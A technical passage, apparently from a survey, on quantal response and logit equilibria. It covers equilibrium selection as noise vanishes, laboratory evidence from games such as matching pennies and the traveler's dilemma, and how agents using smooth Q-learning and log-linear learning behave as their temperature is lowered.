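Z is as good as X against X and Z, and better against Y, so both players choosing Z is the only perfect equilibrium. Yet the logit limit splits evenly between X and Z for any A, because Y becomes exponentially rare as λ grows. With A = 100, players who use the same mixed strategy choose Z 91% of the time at λ = 1, 72% at λ = 5 and 50.6% at λ = 10, so play at λ = 1 is a poor guide to the limit, and vice versa.

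Softmax can also miss an equilibrium that is perfect. Velez and Brown extend another of Myerson's games to a family with these payoffs, where c is positive and, for simplicity, the same for both players:

| | Against First | Against Second | Against Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | −7 − c |
| Second | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Third | −7 − c | −7 | −7 |

Both players choosing Second is a Nash equilibrium, since switching to First would also give a payoff of 0. It is also trembling-hand perfect, because Second is the better action if the opponent mistakenly plays Third more than 1/c times as often as First. But near this equilibrium Third's payoff is about 7 lower than Second's, so a softmax player chooses Third with probability roughly exp(−7λ) or less. First is then worse than Second by at most about c·exp(−7λ), which goes to zero even when multiplied by λ. In the limit, First must be at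 least as likely as Second, so both players choosing Second can't be the limit.

This holds however large c is, but when c is large, the limit poorly predicts behavior at moderate precision. With c = 100,000 and λ = 1, there is a logit QRE in which both players choose Second 99.9% of the time. They avoid First because the other player might choose Third. At λ = 1.5, players choose Third too rarely for this risk to deter them, and no logit QRE near that equilibrium remains.

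### Three players who each want to be in the minority

Ties can also come from the structure of a game with no dominated actions. In the three-player minority game, each player picks one of two sides and wants as few others as possible to pick the same one. If two players choose opposite sides, the third is indifferent, because either side already has one player. Any mix by the third player then gives a Nash equilibrium, because neither of the first two can gain by switching sides.

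Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, identify which equilibria of this game are logit limits. After rescaling, a player whose two opponents choose A with probabilities p and q has a payoff gap, A's payoff minus B's, of 1 − p − q. Suppose the first player settles on A, the second settles on B, and the third mixes. The third player's gap is then (1 − p) − q, the first player's error rate minus the second's. As long as the third player still mixes in the limit, the first two each have a strictly better side, so their error rates shrink exponentially in λ. The third player's gap therefore goes to zero even when multiplied by λ, so that player's mix goes to one half, and no other strict mix can be a limit.

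The pure equilibria, in which two players share a side and the third is alone, survive for a different reason. Each of the two who share is indifferent as long as the other stays put, so neither has a strictly better side and their error rates needn't shrink exponentially. If both err with probability ε and the third almost never errs, staying is better than moving by about ε, and the logit equation becomes approximately

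ln((1 − ε)/ε) = λε.

As λ grows, ε goes to zero but λε grows without bound, so the tie slowly breaks in favour of staying. The two players still err about 16% of the time at λ = 10 and 3.4% at λ = 100. When the third player mixes evenly, the first two err only 0.7% of the time at λ = 10.

In the third kind of limit, all three players mix evenly, which is a logit QRE at every λ. The equilibria with at most one mixing player form a closed loop of six line segments. The only softmax limits are the loop's six corners, the midpoints of its six segments, and the separate equilibrium in which everyone mixes.

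### How much depends on the logit form

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) replaces the softmax formula with four general conditions. Every action has positive probability, and the probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising an action's payoff raises its probability, and an action with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff. The smoothness condition and the last condition together imply that actions with equal payoffs are equally likely. A regular QRE is an equilibrium among players whose response rules meet all four conditions.

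Velez and Brown call a Nash equilibrium empirical if it is the limit of strategies in which a player takes one action more often than another only when its expected payoff is higher. They prove that these are exactly the equilibria that regular QREs can converge to as the response rules approach exact maximization. In the Safe and Risky game, the empirical equilibria are those in which player 1 chooses Safe at least half the time. Softmax converges to the one in which player 1 chooses Safe exactly half the time, while trembling-hand perfection selects the one in which player 1 always chooses Safe.

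Other kinds of noise can give Safe a limiting probability between one half and one. Suppose each player sees the true gap between two actions plus T times an error from a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails. At low temperatures, the probability of a mistake that lowers the payoff by g is then about T/(πg), so it shrinks in proportion to T instead of exponentially. In the Safe and Risky game, λ times the gap approaches 2/(π(3 − 2x)), and the limiting probability of Safe is about 0.61. If the probability of a mistake shrank only like the square root of T, λ times the gap would grow without bound and the probability of Safe would approach one. Monotonicity alone ensures that Risky never has more than half the probability, but whether the limit is exactly one half depends on how quickly mistakes become rare as T falls.

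The same test gives a different result for the three-action family with the parameter c. Both players choosing Second is an empirical equilibrium when c is above 1, though it is never a logit limit. Monotonicity requires only that Third be no more likely than First, so the two can be almost equally likely, and then a loss of c outweighs a gain of 1. Velez and Brown don't expect real players to change their behavior abruptly at c = 1, but they argue that the size of c should matter. Neither perfection nor softmax limits take it into account.

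Shifting the weight in the tails of the errors was enough to reach new equilibria with two actions, but random errors added to payoffs can't reach every empirical equilibrium when there are three or more. Goeree and colleagues had left open whether the two approaches generate the same equilibria, and Velez and Brown answer with a game in which the opponent has a strictly dominant action. Player 1 gets 5 from each of Low, Middle and High if the opponent plays that action, and 1, 2 and 4 respectively if not. If the opponent errs with a small probability δ, Middle is better than Low by δ and High is better than Middle by 2δ. One empirical equilibrium puts probability 0 on Low, 0.4 on Middle and 0.6 on High, since these probabilities follow the order of the payoffs.

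A softmax player can't come close to it. Writing z for λδ, the probability of Middle is

1/(exp(−z) + 1 + exp(2z)),

which is one third when z = 0 and less for any positive z. Velez and Brown prove the same ceiling for every model that adds random errors to payoffs and makes better actions more likely. When the three payoffs are equal, such a model must give each action probability one third. Once they differ, Middle takes over some cases in which errors had put Low narrowly ahead, but loses at least as many to High, because its disadvantage against High is twice its advantage over Low. The result has a practical consequence for experiments. Subjects may get closer and closer to best replies while the λ that a researcher estimates from their choices fails to rise.

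Regular QRE can reach this equilibrium because it places no such restriction on the response rule. One can build a suitable rule from Eric van Damme's model of control costs, in which a player is penalized for keeping the probability of mistakes low, much as a softmax agent is penalized for leaving its reference policy. In equilibrium, the payoff gap between two actions equals the difference between the slopes of the cost function at their probabilities. A cost function can have almost any rising sequence of slopes, so one can choose it to fit any probabilities that follow the order of the payoffs. Velez and Brown use this construction to reach every empirical equilibrium as the costs go to zero.

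Random errors can violate monotonicity even when they are independent. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the errors are large for the first action and tiny for the other two, so the player often takes the action worth 1 but almost never the one worth 2.

If better actions needn't be more likely, vanishing noise doesn't rule out any Nash equilibrium. Velez and Brown prove that each one is the limit of equilibria under some sequence of random errors that shrinks to zero. In Myerson's game, for example, suppose each player overrates the second action by 1/λ, except in a fraction 1/λ² of cases. If the partner takes the first action no more often than that, the first action's true advantage is at most 1/λ², which is smaller than the bias once λ is above 1. Outside that fraction of cases, both players therefore keep choosing the second action, even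 as λ grows and the bias goes to zero. A dispute over whether QRE can be falsified also arises from this freedom to choose the errors.

### Why games played in stages are different

Most payoff matrices have no unreachable equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is approachable if it meets two conditions. Every unused action must be strictly worse than the actions in use, and any mixed probabilities must be stable, in the sense that a small change in payoffs moves them only slightly and leaves no choice about where they go. For two actions a and b that a player uses with limiting probabilities above zero, the logit equation is

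u(a) − u(b) = T ln(s(a)/s(b)),

where u is expected payoff. Near the equilibrium the logarithm stays bounded, so the right-hand side goes to zero with T. The effect is that of a small change in payoffs, while the probabilities of the unused actions are exponentially small. The implicit function theorem then guarantees a logit QRE close to the equilibrium at every low enough temperature.

John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that all equilibria meet these conditions with probability one when the entries of the payoff matrix are independent draws from continuous distributions. An isolated equilibrium can still fail them. In Myerson's game, the equilibrium in which both players choose their second action is isolated, but it fails the first condition because the unused first action gives the same payoff.

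In a game played in stages, however, the entries of the matrix can't all vary independently. Suppose a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and a shop owner then decides whether to tolerate the newcomer or start a price war. The newcomer gets 0 by staying out, −1 by entering and being tolerated, and −3 in a price war. The owner gets 0 in a price war and 2 otherwise. If the newcomer stays out, both of the owner's plans lead to the same ending, so they tie no matter what payoffs are assigned to the three possible endings.

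This game has the same structure as the Safe and Risky game when written as a matrix of complete plans. Staying out corresponds to Left, tolerating to Safe and the price war to Risky. The newcomer's payoffs differ from player 2's, but the gaps between actions are the same, so the earlier table still applies. The owner plans a price war 49.6% of the time at λ = 3 and half the time in the limit, even though carrying out the plan would lower the owner's payoff by 2.

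The plan persists because the owner's incentive to drop it is 2 multiplied by the tiny probability that the newcomer enters. If the owner instead chooses after the newcomer has entered, the incentive is the full 2. The probability of a price war is then 1/(1 + exp(2λ)), which is 0.25% at λ = 3 and goes to zero as λ increases.

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), also by McKelvey and Palfrey, builds an equilibrium theory on this second kind of choice. In its agent QRE, a separate agent acts at each decision point and responds to the expected payoffs from that point on. For almost all payoffs, following the logit version to the limit selects a single sequential equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan is also optimal at points that play never reaches, given reasonable beliefs about how play could have got there. *Computing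 sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) shows more generally that the limit of any convergent sequence of agent QREs is a sequential equilibrium.

At positive temperatures, every point in the game has some chance of being reached, so a player who doesn't know exactly what has happened can always use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each history is. These likelihoods depend on ratios of probabilities that may all approach zero. The 2010 paper's algorithm makes the ratios practical to follow by working with the logarithms of the probabilities.

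Sequential equilibrium does not rule out every weakly dominated action. If the players in the Safe and Risky game choose at the same time, each has only one decision, so agent QRE is the same as ordinary logit QRE. Player 1 still takes Risky half the time in the limit, and this is a sequential equilibrium because Risky is a best reply to Left. Even an equilibrium that is perfect with respect to trembles at each decision point can be weakly dominated when one compares complete plans, as Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*.

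The difference between the two versions of the market game also conflicts with an old principle of game theory, that rational play should depend only on the matrix of complete plans. Under that principle, it can't matter whether the owner commits to a plan beforehand or waits to see what the newcomer does. Agent QRE predicts that it does matter. McKelvey and Palfrey found that its predictions matched some of the results of Schotter and colleagues, whose 1994 experiments compared games that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter under the principle.

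## Games with one equilibrium in which noisy players behave differently

If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, logit QREs converge to it as the temperature falls to zero. But the equilibrium may still be a poor predictor of play at positive temperatures. The players may get close to it only at extremely low temperatures, and they may first move away from it as the temperature falls.

### Matching pennies with one large prize

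In matching pennies, Row wants the two players' choices to match and Column wants them to differ. In this version, one of the matches is worth much more to Row than the other. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let t be the probability of Top and l the probability of Left. Top is better than Bottom by 10l − 1, and Right is better than Left by 2t − 1. In the only Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so l = 0.1 and t = 0.5. Row's own payoffs have no effect on t, because Row's probabilities must make Column indifferent. Raising the prize from 9 to 900 would make Column choose Left less often but would not change t.

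A logit QRE satisfies

ln(t/(1 − t)) = λ(10l − 1) and ln((1 − l)/l) = λ(2t − 1).

| λ | Probability of Top | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.100 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Row plays Top half the time at both ends of the table, but nearly 90% of the time when λ is a little above 1. Against a random opponent, Top is worth 4 more than Bottom, so Row shifts strongly toward Top as soon as λ rises above 0. Column gains from choosing Right only when Row plays Top more than half the time, and never gains more than 1. Both players earn more at λ = 1 than in the Nash equilibrium. Row gets 2.59 on average instead of 0.9, and Column gets 0.65 instead of 0.5.

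Rearranging the second equation gives Row's distance from one half exactly:

t = 1/2 + ln((1 − l)/l)/(2λ).

As λ grows, l approaches 0.1 and the logarithm approaches ln 9, so t is approximately 1/2 + ln 9/(2λ). At λ = 10 this gives 0.610, and the true value is 0.607. To keep Row close to indifferent, Column has to choose Right nine times as often as Left. A softmax player does that only if Right's expected payoff exceeds Left's by T ln 9, which requires Row to play Top more than half the time.

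The error shrinks in proportion to T, as it does near the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, rather than exponentially in 1/T. Row's choice probability comes within one percentage point of one half only when λ reaches about 110.

### What people do in these games

Jack Ochs published an experiment on such games in 1995, in which subjects played repeatedly with random matching. One version had a prize of 4 instead of 9, so that the Nash equilibrium has Top at 50% and Left at 20%. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, refits the logit model to the results, with payoffs converted to 1982 US cents:

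| Rounds | Top, observed | Left, observed | Fitted λ | Top, logit | Left, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | about 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

For the first 48 rounds, both players deviate from Nash play in the direction that the logit model predicts, though Row at first deviates less than predicted. The fit for rounds 33–48 is almost perfect. In the four rounds covered by the table's last row, Top was the better action for Row and Left was the better action for Column, given how their opponents were playing. Both sides chose the better action less than half the time, so they had not suddenly converged to exact maximization, although the last row makes it look as if they had. A second method, which takes observed play as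 given and measures how well each side responded to it, estimates λ at zero for the same four rounds.

Estimates of λ from games like this one can be imprecise even if the model is correct. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each from a logit QRE with λ = 1.5, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2. Row's choices provide little information about λ in this range because the model predicts that Row plays Top about 61% of the time at both λ = 1.57 and λ = 3.31.

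A larger asymmetry produces a larger effect. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had subjects play matching pennies once. When each match paid Row 80 cents and each mismatch 40, 48% of Row players chose Top. Raising the payoff for matching on Top to 320 cents increased that share to 96%, and cutting the payoff to 44 cents reduced the share to 8%. The Nash prediction is 50% in all three cases. Column players were close to Nash play, choosing Left 16% of the time in the 320-cent game, where the equilibrium prediction is 12.5%.

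### The traveler's dilemma

In matching pennies, noise moves play away from a mixed equilibrium. The traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, has a pure equilibrium, but noise can still move play across the whole range of actions.

Two travelers have lost identical items and separately claim compensation, say between 80 and 200 cents. The airline pays both travelers the lower claim, plus a reward of R for the one who made it and minus a penalty of R for the other. If the claims are equal, each traveler gets the amount claimed.

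If both travelers claim the same amount above 80, either can gain by claiming one cent less, giving up a cent to earn the reward R. This undercutting stops only at 80, so for any R above one cent, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80.

The size of R matters a lot once the other traveler might err. Raising a claim by one cent gains a cent if the other claim is higher still, but loses about 2R if the other claim falls between the old claim and the new one, because a reward turns into a penalty. Suppose the other traveler usually claims 80 but, with probability e, makes a claim drawn evenly from the whole range. The best claim above 80 is then 200 − 2R. With R = 5, this is 190, which earns about 75 + 60e on average, while claiming 80 earns 80 + 5e. The best reply therefore moves from 80 to 190 once the other traveler errs just over 9% of the time. With R = 50, the other traveler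 would have to err about 97% of the time before any higher claim beat 80, and with R = 80, the best reply is still 80 even if the other traveler's claims are completely random.

When R is small, the errors feed on themselves, since each traveler who claims more gives the other a reason to claim more. Let f be the density of claims at x and G the share of claims above x. The softmax rule then gives

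f′/f = λ(G − 2Rf),

where the expression in brackets is the gain from raising the claim slightly. Treated as a function of G, the density solves a linear equation, and the solution is

f = G/(2R) + T/(4R²) + C·exp(2RG/T),

with the constant C set so that the claims run from exactly 80 to 200.

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt tested the game in 1999 with these payoffs. Six groups of students, each with its own R, played ten rounds with random rematching. The table compares the average claim over the last five rounds with the logit average at a single temperature of 8.5 cents, close to the value that fits the data best:

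| R (cents) | Nash | Observed average | Logit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 195 | 183 |
| 10 | 80 | 186 | 174 |
| 20 | 80 | 119 | 149 |
| 25 | 80 | 138 | 133 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 | 95 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | 88 |

The Nash equilibrium predicts claims accurately when the penalty is large, but is about as far off as it could be when the penalty is small. The logit model fits the overall pattern with one free parameter. Its prediction is off by 30 cents at R = 20, where subjects claimed less than they did at R = 25. Only one group played at each penalty, so that reversal may be due more to differences between the groups than to the penalty.

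The claims fall very slowly as the temperature decreases. With R = 5, the solution above gives an average of about 183 at both T = 8.5 and T = 1, and about 163 at T = 0.1. For small T, the average is roughly 200 − 2R(ln(2R/T) − 1) until the claims reach the bottom of the range, so dividing the temperature by ten lowers the average by only about 23 cents. The claims concentrate at 80 only when the temperature is below about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

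A fitted temperature is more convincing if it also predicts the results of a different experiment. Goeree and colleagues describe such a test, in which two firms choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sells one unit, and the other must match its price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each firm therefore wants to undercut the other, and the only Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. The average price was just under 70 when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8. The logit model, using the precision estimated from the traveler's dilemma, predicts 78 and 128.

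### When the number of players grows as well

A group of N people needs one volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everybody gets 0.8, and each volunteer loses 0.2. This game has several Nash equilibria, but only one in which all players volunteer with the same probability. In that equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers is (1/4)^(N/(N−1)), which rises from 6% with two players to 22% with twelve and approaches 25% as the group grows.

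At any fixed λ, the opposite happens in a large enough group. Volunteering never lowers a player's payoff by more than 0.2, so a softmax player volunteers with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(0.2λ)), and with enough players somebody almost certainly volunteers. Letting T go to zero first and N to infinity second gives a failure rate of 25%, while taking the limits in the other order gives zero. In the experiment that Goeree and colleagues report, failures became steadily rarer as groups grew from 3 people to 12.

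### Several logit equilibria around one Nash equilibrium

So far each temperature has had one logit QRE, or one that mattered. The folds in the stag hunt joined curves that led to different Nash equilibria, but a game with a single Nash equilibrium can also have more than one logit QRE that matters at the same temperature. Harris and colleagues show in the March 2026 issue of *Games and Economic Behavior* that this can happen even with two players who have two actions each. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other player does.

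Let mutual cooperation pay 23 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a player who defects alone gets 44 and one who cooperates alone gets 0. Defecting gains 21 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, a logit QRE satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −λ(1 + 20q) and ln(q/(1 − q)) = −λ(1 + 20p).

| λ | Cooperation when both play alike | Cooperation in the lopsided equilibria |
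|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23.9% | none exist |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 32.6% and 2.3% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 26.1% and 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 11.3% and 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.9% | none exist |

Either player can be the more cooperative one, so each middle row describes three equilibria. Cooperating is always a mistake here, but how much payoff it loses depends on how often the other player cooperates. A player whose partner often cooperates loses a great deal by cooperating too, and so rarely does. The partner then faces a near-certain defector and loses only about 1 by cooperating, and so continues to cooperate often.

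When the players have equal precisions, the three equilibria exist for λ between about 0.35 and 3.07. The path from uniform play forks into three branches at the lower value, and the branches rejoin at the upper value. Harris and colleagues call this shape a "pleated loop". If one player loses slightly less than the other by cooperating, the first fork breaks up and the path from uniform play bends toward the equilibrium in which that player cooperates more, though every path still ends at mutual defection.

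The effect occurs only when the losses are very unequal. *Mathematica code for the topological analysis of Thom’s Catastrophes* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2024) gives the range of games in which it occurs. For a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, this range requires one of the two gains from defecting to be more than about eleven times the other. The gains are usually much closer in laboratory versions. Goeree and colleagues discuss one game in which defecting gains 5 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, and another in which it gains 2 and 3.5. At λ = 0.4, the logit model predicts cooperation rates of 16% in the first and 22% in the second. Subjects cooperated 10–20% of the time in most rounds of the first and 20–25% in the later rounds of the second.

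Matching pennies can't have this kind of multiplicity at any precision. The fold condition in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* requires the slopes of the two players' responses to multiply to one. In matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other to differ, so the slopes have opposite signs and their product can't be positive.

The traveler's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, but it can have more than one logit QRE because claims come in whole cents. With R = 5 and T = 0.4 cents, the average claim is around 175 in one QRE, while in another both travelers claim 80 with probability above 99.9%. Which of the two describes a pair of players depends on how their play developed.

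### Can any behavior be a quantal response equilibrium?

The logit model has one free parameter, but the general definition of QRE lets a researcher choose the whole distribution of the errors that players make in judging payoffs. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that with this freedom, any behavior in a finite game that gives every action positive probability is a QRE for some set of errors that each average zero. This is true even if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must instead have the same distribution for every action.

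Suppose that defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating, but players cooperate 80% of the time. Independent errors can explain this if players value defection correctly but overrate cooperation by 1.5 with probability 0.8 and underrate it by 6 with probability 0.2. The error averages zero, and cooperation looks better 80% of the time.

In the construction with identical distributions, defection's error is uniform between −3.75 and 3.75. Cooperation's error is 1.5 higher, except that values above 3.75 wrap around to the bottom of the range. Both errors are therefore uniform over the same range, but cooperation's error is 1.5 higher than defection's in 80% of cases and 6 lower in the rest, so the players again cooperate 80% of the time.

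Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly every application assumes errors that are both independent and identically distributed. Either of two such errors is equally likely to be larger, so a player chooses the better of two actions at least half the time, which rules out 80% cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the matching pennies game with the prize of 9, the same assumption limits how often each player can choose each action. If Row chose Top less than half the time, Column would choose Left more than half the time. Top would then be much better for Row, who would choose it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Row must therefore choose Top at least half the time, and by similar reasoning Column must choose Left between 10% and 50% of the time. Whatever the shape of the errors, these limits allow a fifth of all possible combinations of the two probabilities, and the logit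 model with one λ for both players allows only a curve. In Ochs's game, where the corresponding limits for Left are 20% and 50%, choices in the first three blocks of rounds satisfy the limits, but those in the last four rounds do not.

Haile and colleagues agree that the combined assumption has testable consequences, but they argue that how restrictive it is varies from game to game. They discuss a three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey that has a single Nash equilibrium. Once λ is above a modest level, each player almost never uses one of the actions, and the logit QREs include nearly every split of the remaining probability between the other two, provided a particular one of them is at least as likely as the other, so a good fit in that game is weak evidence for the logit form.

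They also doubt that the assumption is always reasonable. People may misjudge large payoffs by more than small ones, and they may make similar errors about similar actions. The hunter with four names for the same action illustrates the second problem, because independent errors give that action four separate chances to look best.

Their preferred tests compare games that have different payoffs but the same distribution of errors. Between such games, an action whose expected payoff rises while the others' stay fixed can't become less likely. More generally, if a player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs have risen relative to the player's average, the combined probability of the top one, the top two, and so on can't fall. These predictions don't require the errors to be independent or identically distributed.

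The evidence for a fixed error distribution is mixed. Capra and colleagues fitted data from six penalty levels with one temperature, but Haile and colleagues point out that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each treatment. They cite a 2002 study by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it, and a 2004 study by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games.

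In the logit model, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Row in the game above should then play Top 61% of the time instead of 89%, although the Nash equilibrium doesn't change. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested predictions of this kind in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), using asymmetric games with a single mixed equilibrium, and found little support for them. The model fitted significantly better once they allowed players to differ in precision.

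## Agents that learn together while their temperature is lowered

Whether agents who adjust to one another reach a logit QRE, and which one they reach, depends on how they learn and how fast the temperature changes as they learn.

### Smooth Q-learning

In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and moves it a little toward each new payoff. Suppose the agent chooses by softmax over these estimates, and its updates are small and frequent enough to treat time as continuous. With a suitable unit of time, its probability x(a) of taking action a then changes according to

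x′(a)/x(a) = u(a) − ū − T(ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b)),

where u(a) is the action's expected payoff against the other agents' current strategies and ū is the agent's average payoff. Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call this rule smooth Q-learning. The difference u(a) − ū moves probability toward actions that pay more than average, while the term with T moves it back toward uniform play.

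At a rest point where every action has positive probability, the right-hand side is zero for every action. Then u(a) − T ln x(a) is the same number for all of them, so x(a) is proportional to exp(u(a)/T). The rest points are therefore exactly the logit QREs. With two actions the rule is simpler still. If z is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) and g the payoff gap, then

z′ = g − Tz,

so the log-odds drift toward g/T, the value that an immediate softmax response would give them.

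Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learners reach a rest point in potential games. In these games, whenever one player switches actions, a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The stag hunt is an example, with a potential of 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. The expected potential plus the sum of each agent's entropy times its temperature rises along every path until learning stops, so the agents can't cycle. The proof allows each agent its own temperature and also covers weighted potential games, in which each player's payoff changes are a fixed multiple of the changes in the potential.

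### Raising the temperature and lowering it again

Start two smooth Q-learners near all-stag at T = 0.1 and raise the temperature slowly. They follow the upper part of the stag hunt's second curve, which ends at a fold at T ≈ 0.28. Beyond the fold, the only equilibrium left is the one near all-hare, and the hunters slide down to it. When the temperature falls again, they stay there:

| T | Probability of stag, T rising | Probability of stag, T falling |
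|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99995 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.20 | 0.992 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.25 | 0.972 | 0.000006 |
| 0.30 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

This dependence on past temperatures is called hysteresis. At T = 0.2 the equilibria in both columns are stable, and an unstable equilibrium at p = 0.829 separates them. Hunters who start with the same p move toward the higher equilibrium if they start above that value and toward the lower one if they start below it. Folds on the principal branch have the same effect. The hunters whose reference policy hunts stag 74% of the time drop from p ≈ 0.63 to p ≈ 0.25 as λ passes 1.070, because the part of the curve between those two values is unstable.

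Raising one hunter's temperature is enough to cause the drop. If the other hunter stays at T = 0.1, the pair leaves all-stag once the first hunter's temperature passes about 0.54. Leonardos and Piliouras report the same pattern in a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs, where a temporary increase in exploration moved the agents from an equilibrium worth 3 each to one worth 1.5 each.

Exploration can also help. In another of the paper's games, the risk-dominant equilibrium pays both agents more, and exploring moves agents there from the worse equilibrium. When two players prefer different equilibria, as Ann and Bob do, the result depends on who explores, when and how much. The paper traces the difference to the shape of the set of equilibria across all possible pairs of temperatures. This set has two disconnected pieces when the agents' interests are aligned, as in the stag hunt, but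 forms one connected surface for Ann and Bob.

The gain or loss from exploration has no upper limit. Suppose two hunters get M each if both hunt stag, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hare hunter gets M − 0.5 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter. A hunter who switches alone loses 0.5 by leaving all-stag and 1 by leaving all-hare, so all-hare is risk-dominant for any M above 1. Enough exploration then cuts each hunter's payoff from M to 1, a loss that grows with M.

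The paper's larger experiment used two agents with ten actions each and a randomly generated potential. From 100 starting points, one near each pair of actions, the agents first settled at various local maxima. High exploration then brought every run close to uniform play, and after cooling, all the runs ended at the same point, which in this game was the potential's global maximum. The global maximum needn't be good for the agents. In the stag hunt, it has both agents hunting hare, although both would do better if they hunted stag together.

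### Whether learning or cooling finishes first

Smooth Q-learning describes average behavior, so chance never moves the agents from one stable equilibrium to another. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) describes log-linear learning, in which each agent holds a definite action and, at each step, one randomly chosen agent revises its action by softmax against the others' current actions. Unlikely revisions can then move the group from any combination of actions to any other.

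In a potential game with potential Φ, the long-run probability of each action profile is proportional to exp(Φ/T). If profiles a and b differ in one agent's action, the chance of moving from a to b, divided by the chance of moving back, is exp((Φ(b) − Φ(a))/T). Under the long-run probabilities, moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent, and the probabilities stay constant. This distribution is a softmax over whole profiles, with the potential as the value. As T falls to zero, it concentrates on the profiles that maximize the potential. Profiles that keep positive probability in this limit are called stochastically stable, and *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) uses this result to find them in coordination games on large networks.

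For the stag hunt, the expected number of revisions before the hunters first get from one equilibrium to the other is easy to compute:

| T | Long-run share of time at all-stag | Revisions from all-stag to all-hare | Revisions from all-hare to all-stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 18 | 865 |
| 0.2 | 0.0045% | 300 | 6.6 million |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 44,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 970 million | 2 × 10²⁶ |

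At low temperatures the waits are about 2exp(1/T) and 2exp(3/T). The 1 and 3 are the drops in potential the hunters must go through to leave, because the potential is 0 when their choices differ.

If learning time goes to infinity first and T then goes to zero, the hunters end at all-hare wherever they began. If T goes to zero first, the hunters make no mistakes, so both pure equilibria are absorbing, as Staudigl notes of coordination games in general, and hunters who start at all-stag stay there forever. A real system has finite time and a positive temperature, so its outcome depends on how its number of revisions compares with exp(1/T). After a million revisions, two hunters who started at all-stag will almost certainly have left it at T = 0.1, but will almost certainly still be there at T = 0.05.

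The same comparison shows how slowly the temperature must fall to get the long-run answer. Let the temperature after t revisions be c/ln t. A hunter revising at all-stag then errs with probability about exp(−1/T), which equals t^(−1/c). If c is at least 1, these probabilities add up to infinity, and the hunters are certain to leave all-stag eventually. If c is below 1, the sum is finite, and they may stay there forever. The fastest schedule of this kind that guarantees they leave, c = 1, is very slow by practical standards, because the temperature is still 0.07 after a million revisions.

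The selection of potential maximizers is also fragile. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, show that it fails outside exact potential games, and that the equilibrium selected can depend on who gets to revise and when. Ann and Bob's game illustrates the first failure. If Bob's original payoffs are multiplied by five, matching on Left gives Ann 4 and Bob 15, and matching on Right gives them 9 and 5. Left is still risk-dominant and maximizes the weighted potential. But the smallest loss from a mistake that leads away from Left is Ann's loss of 4, while the smallest from a mistake that leads away from Right is Bob's loss of 5. Right is therefore harder to leave, and log-linear learning settles there as T falls, while the principal branch goes to Left. With Bob's original payoffs, learning settles on Left and the principal branch goes to Right, so these two ways of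 taking a common temperature to zero disagree in both versions. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that when a game is close to an exact potential game, the potential of that nearby game still approximately describes long-run play.

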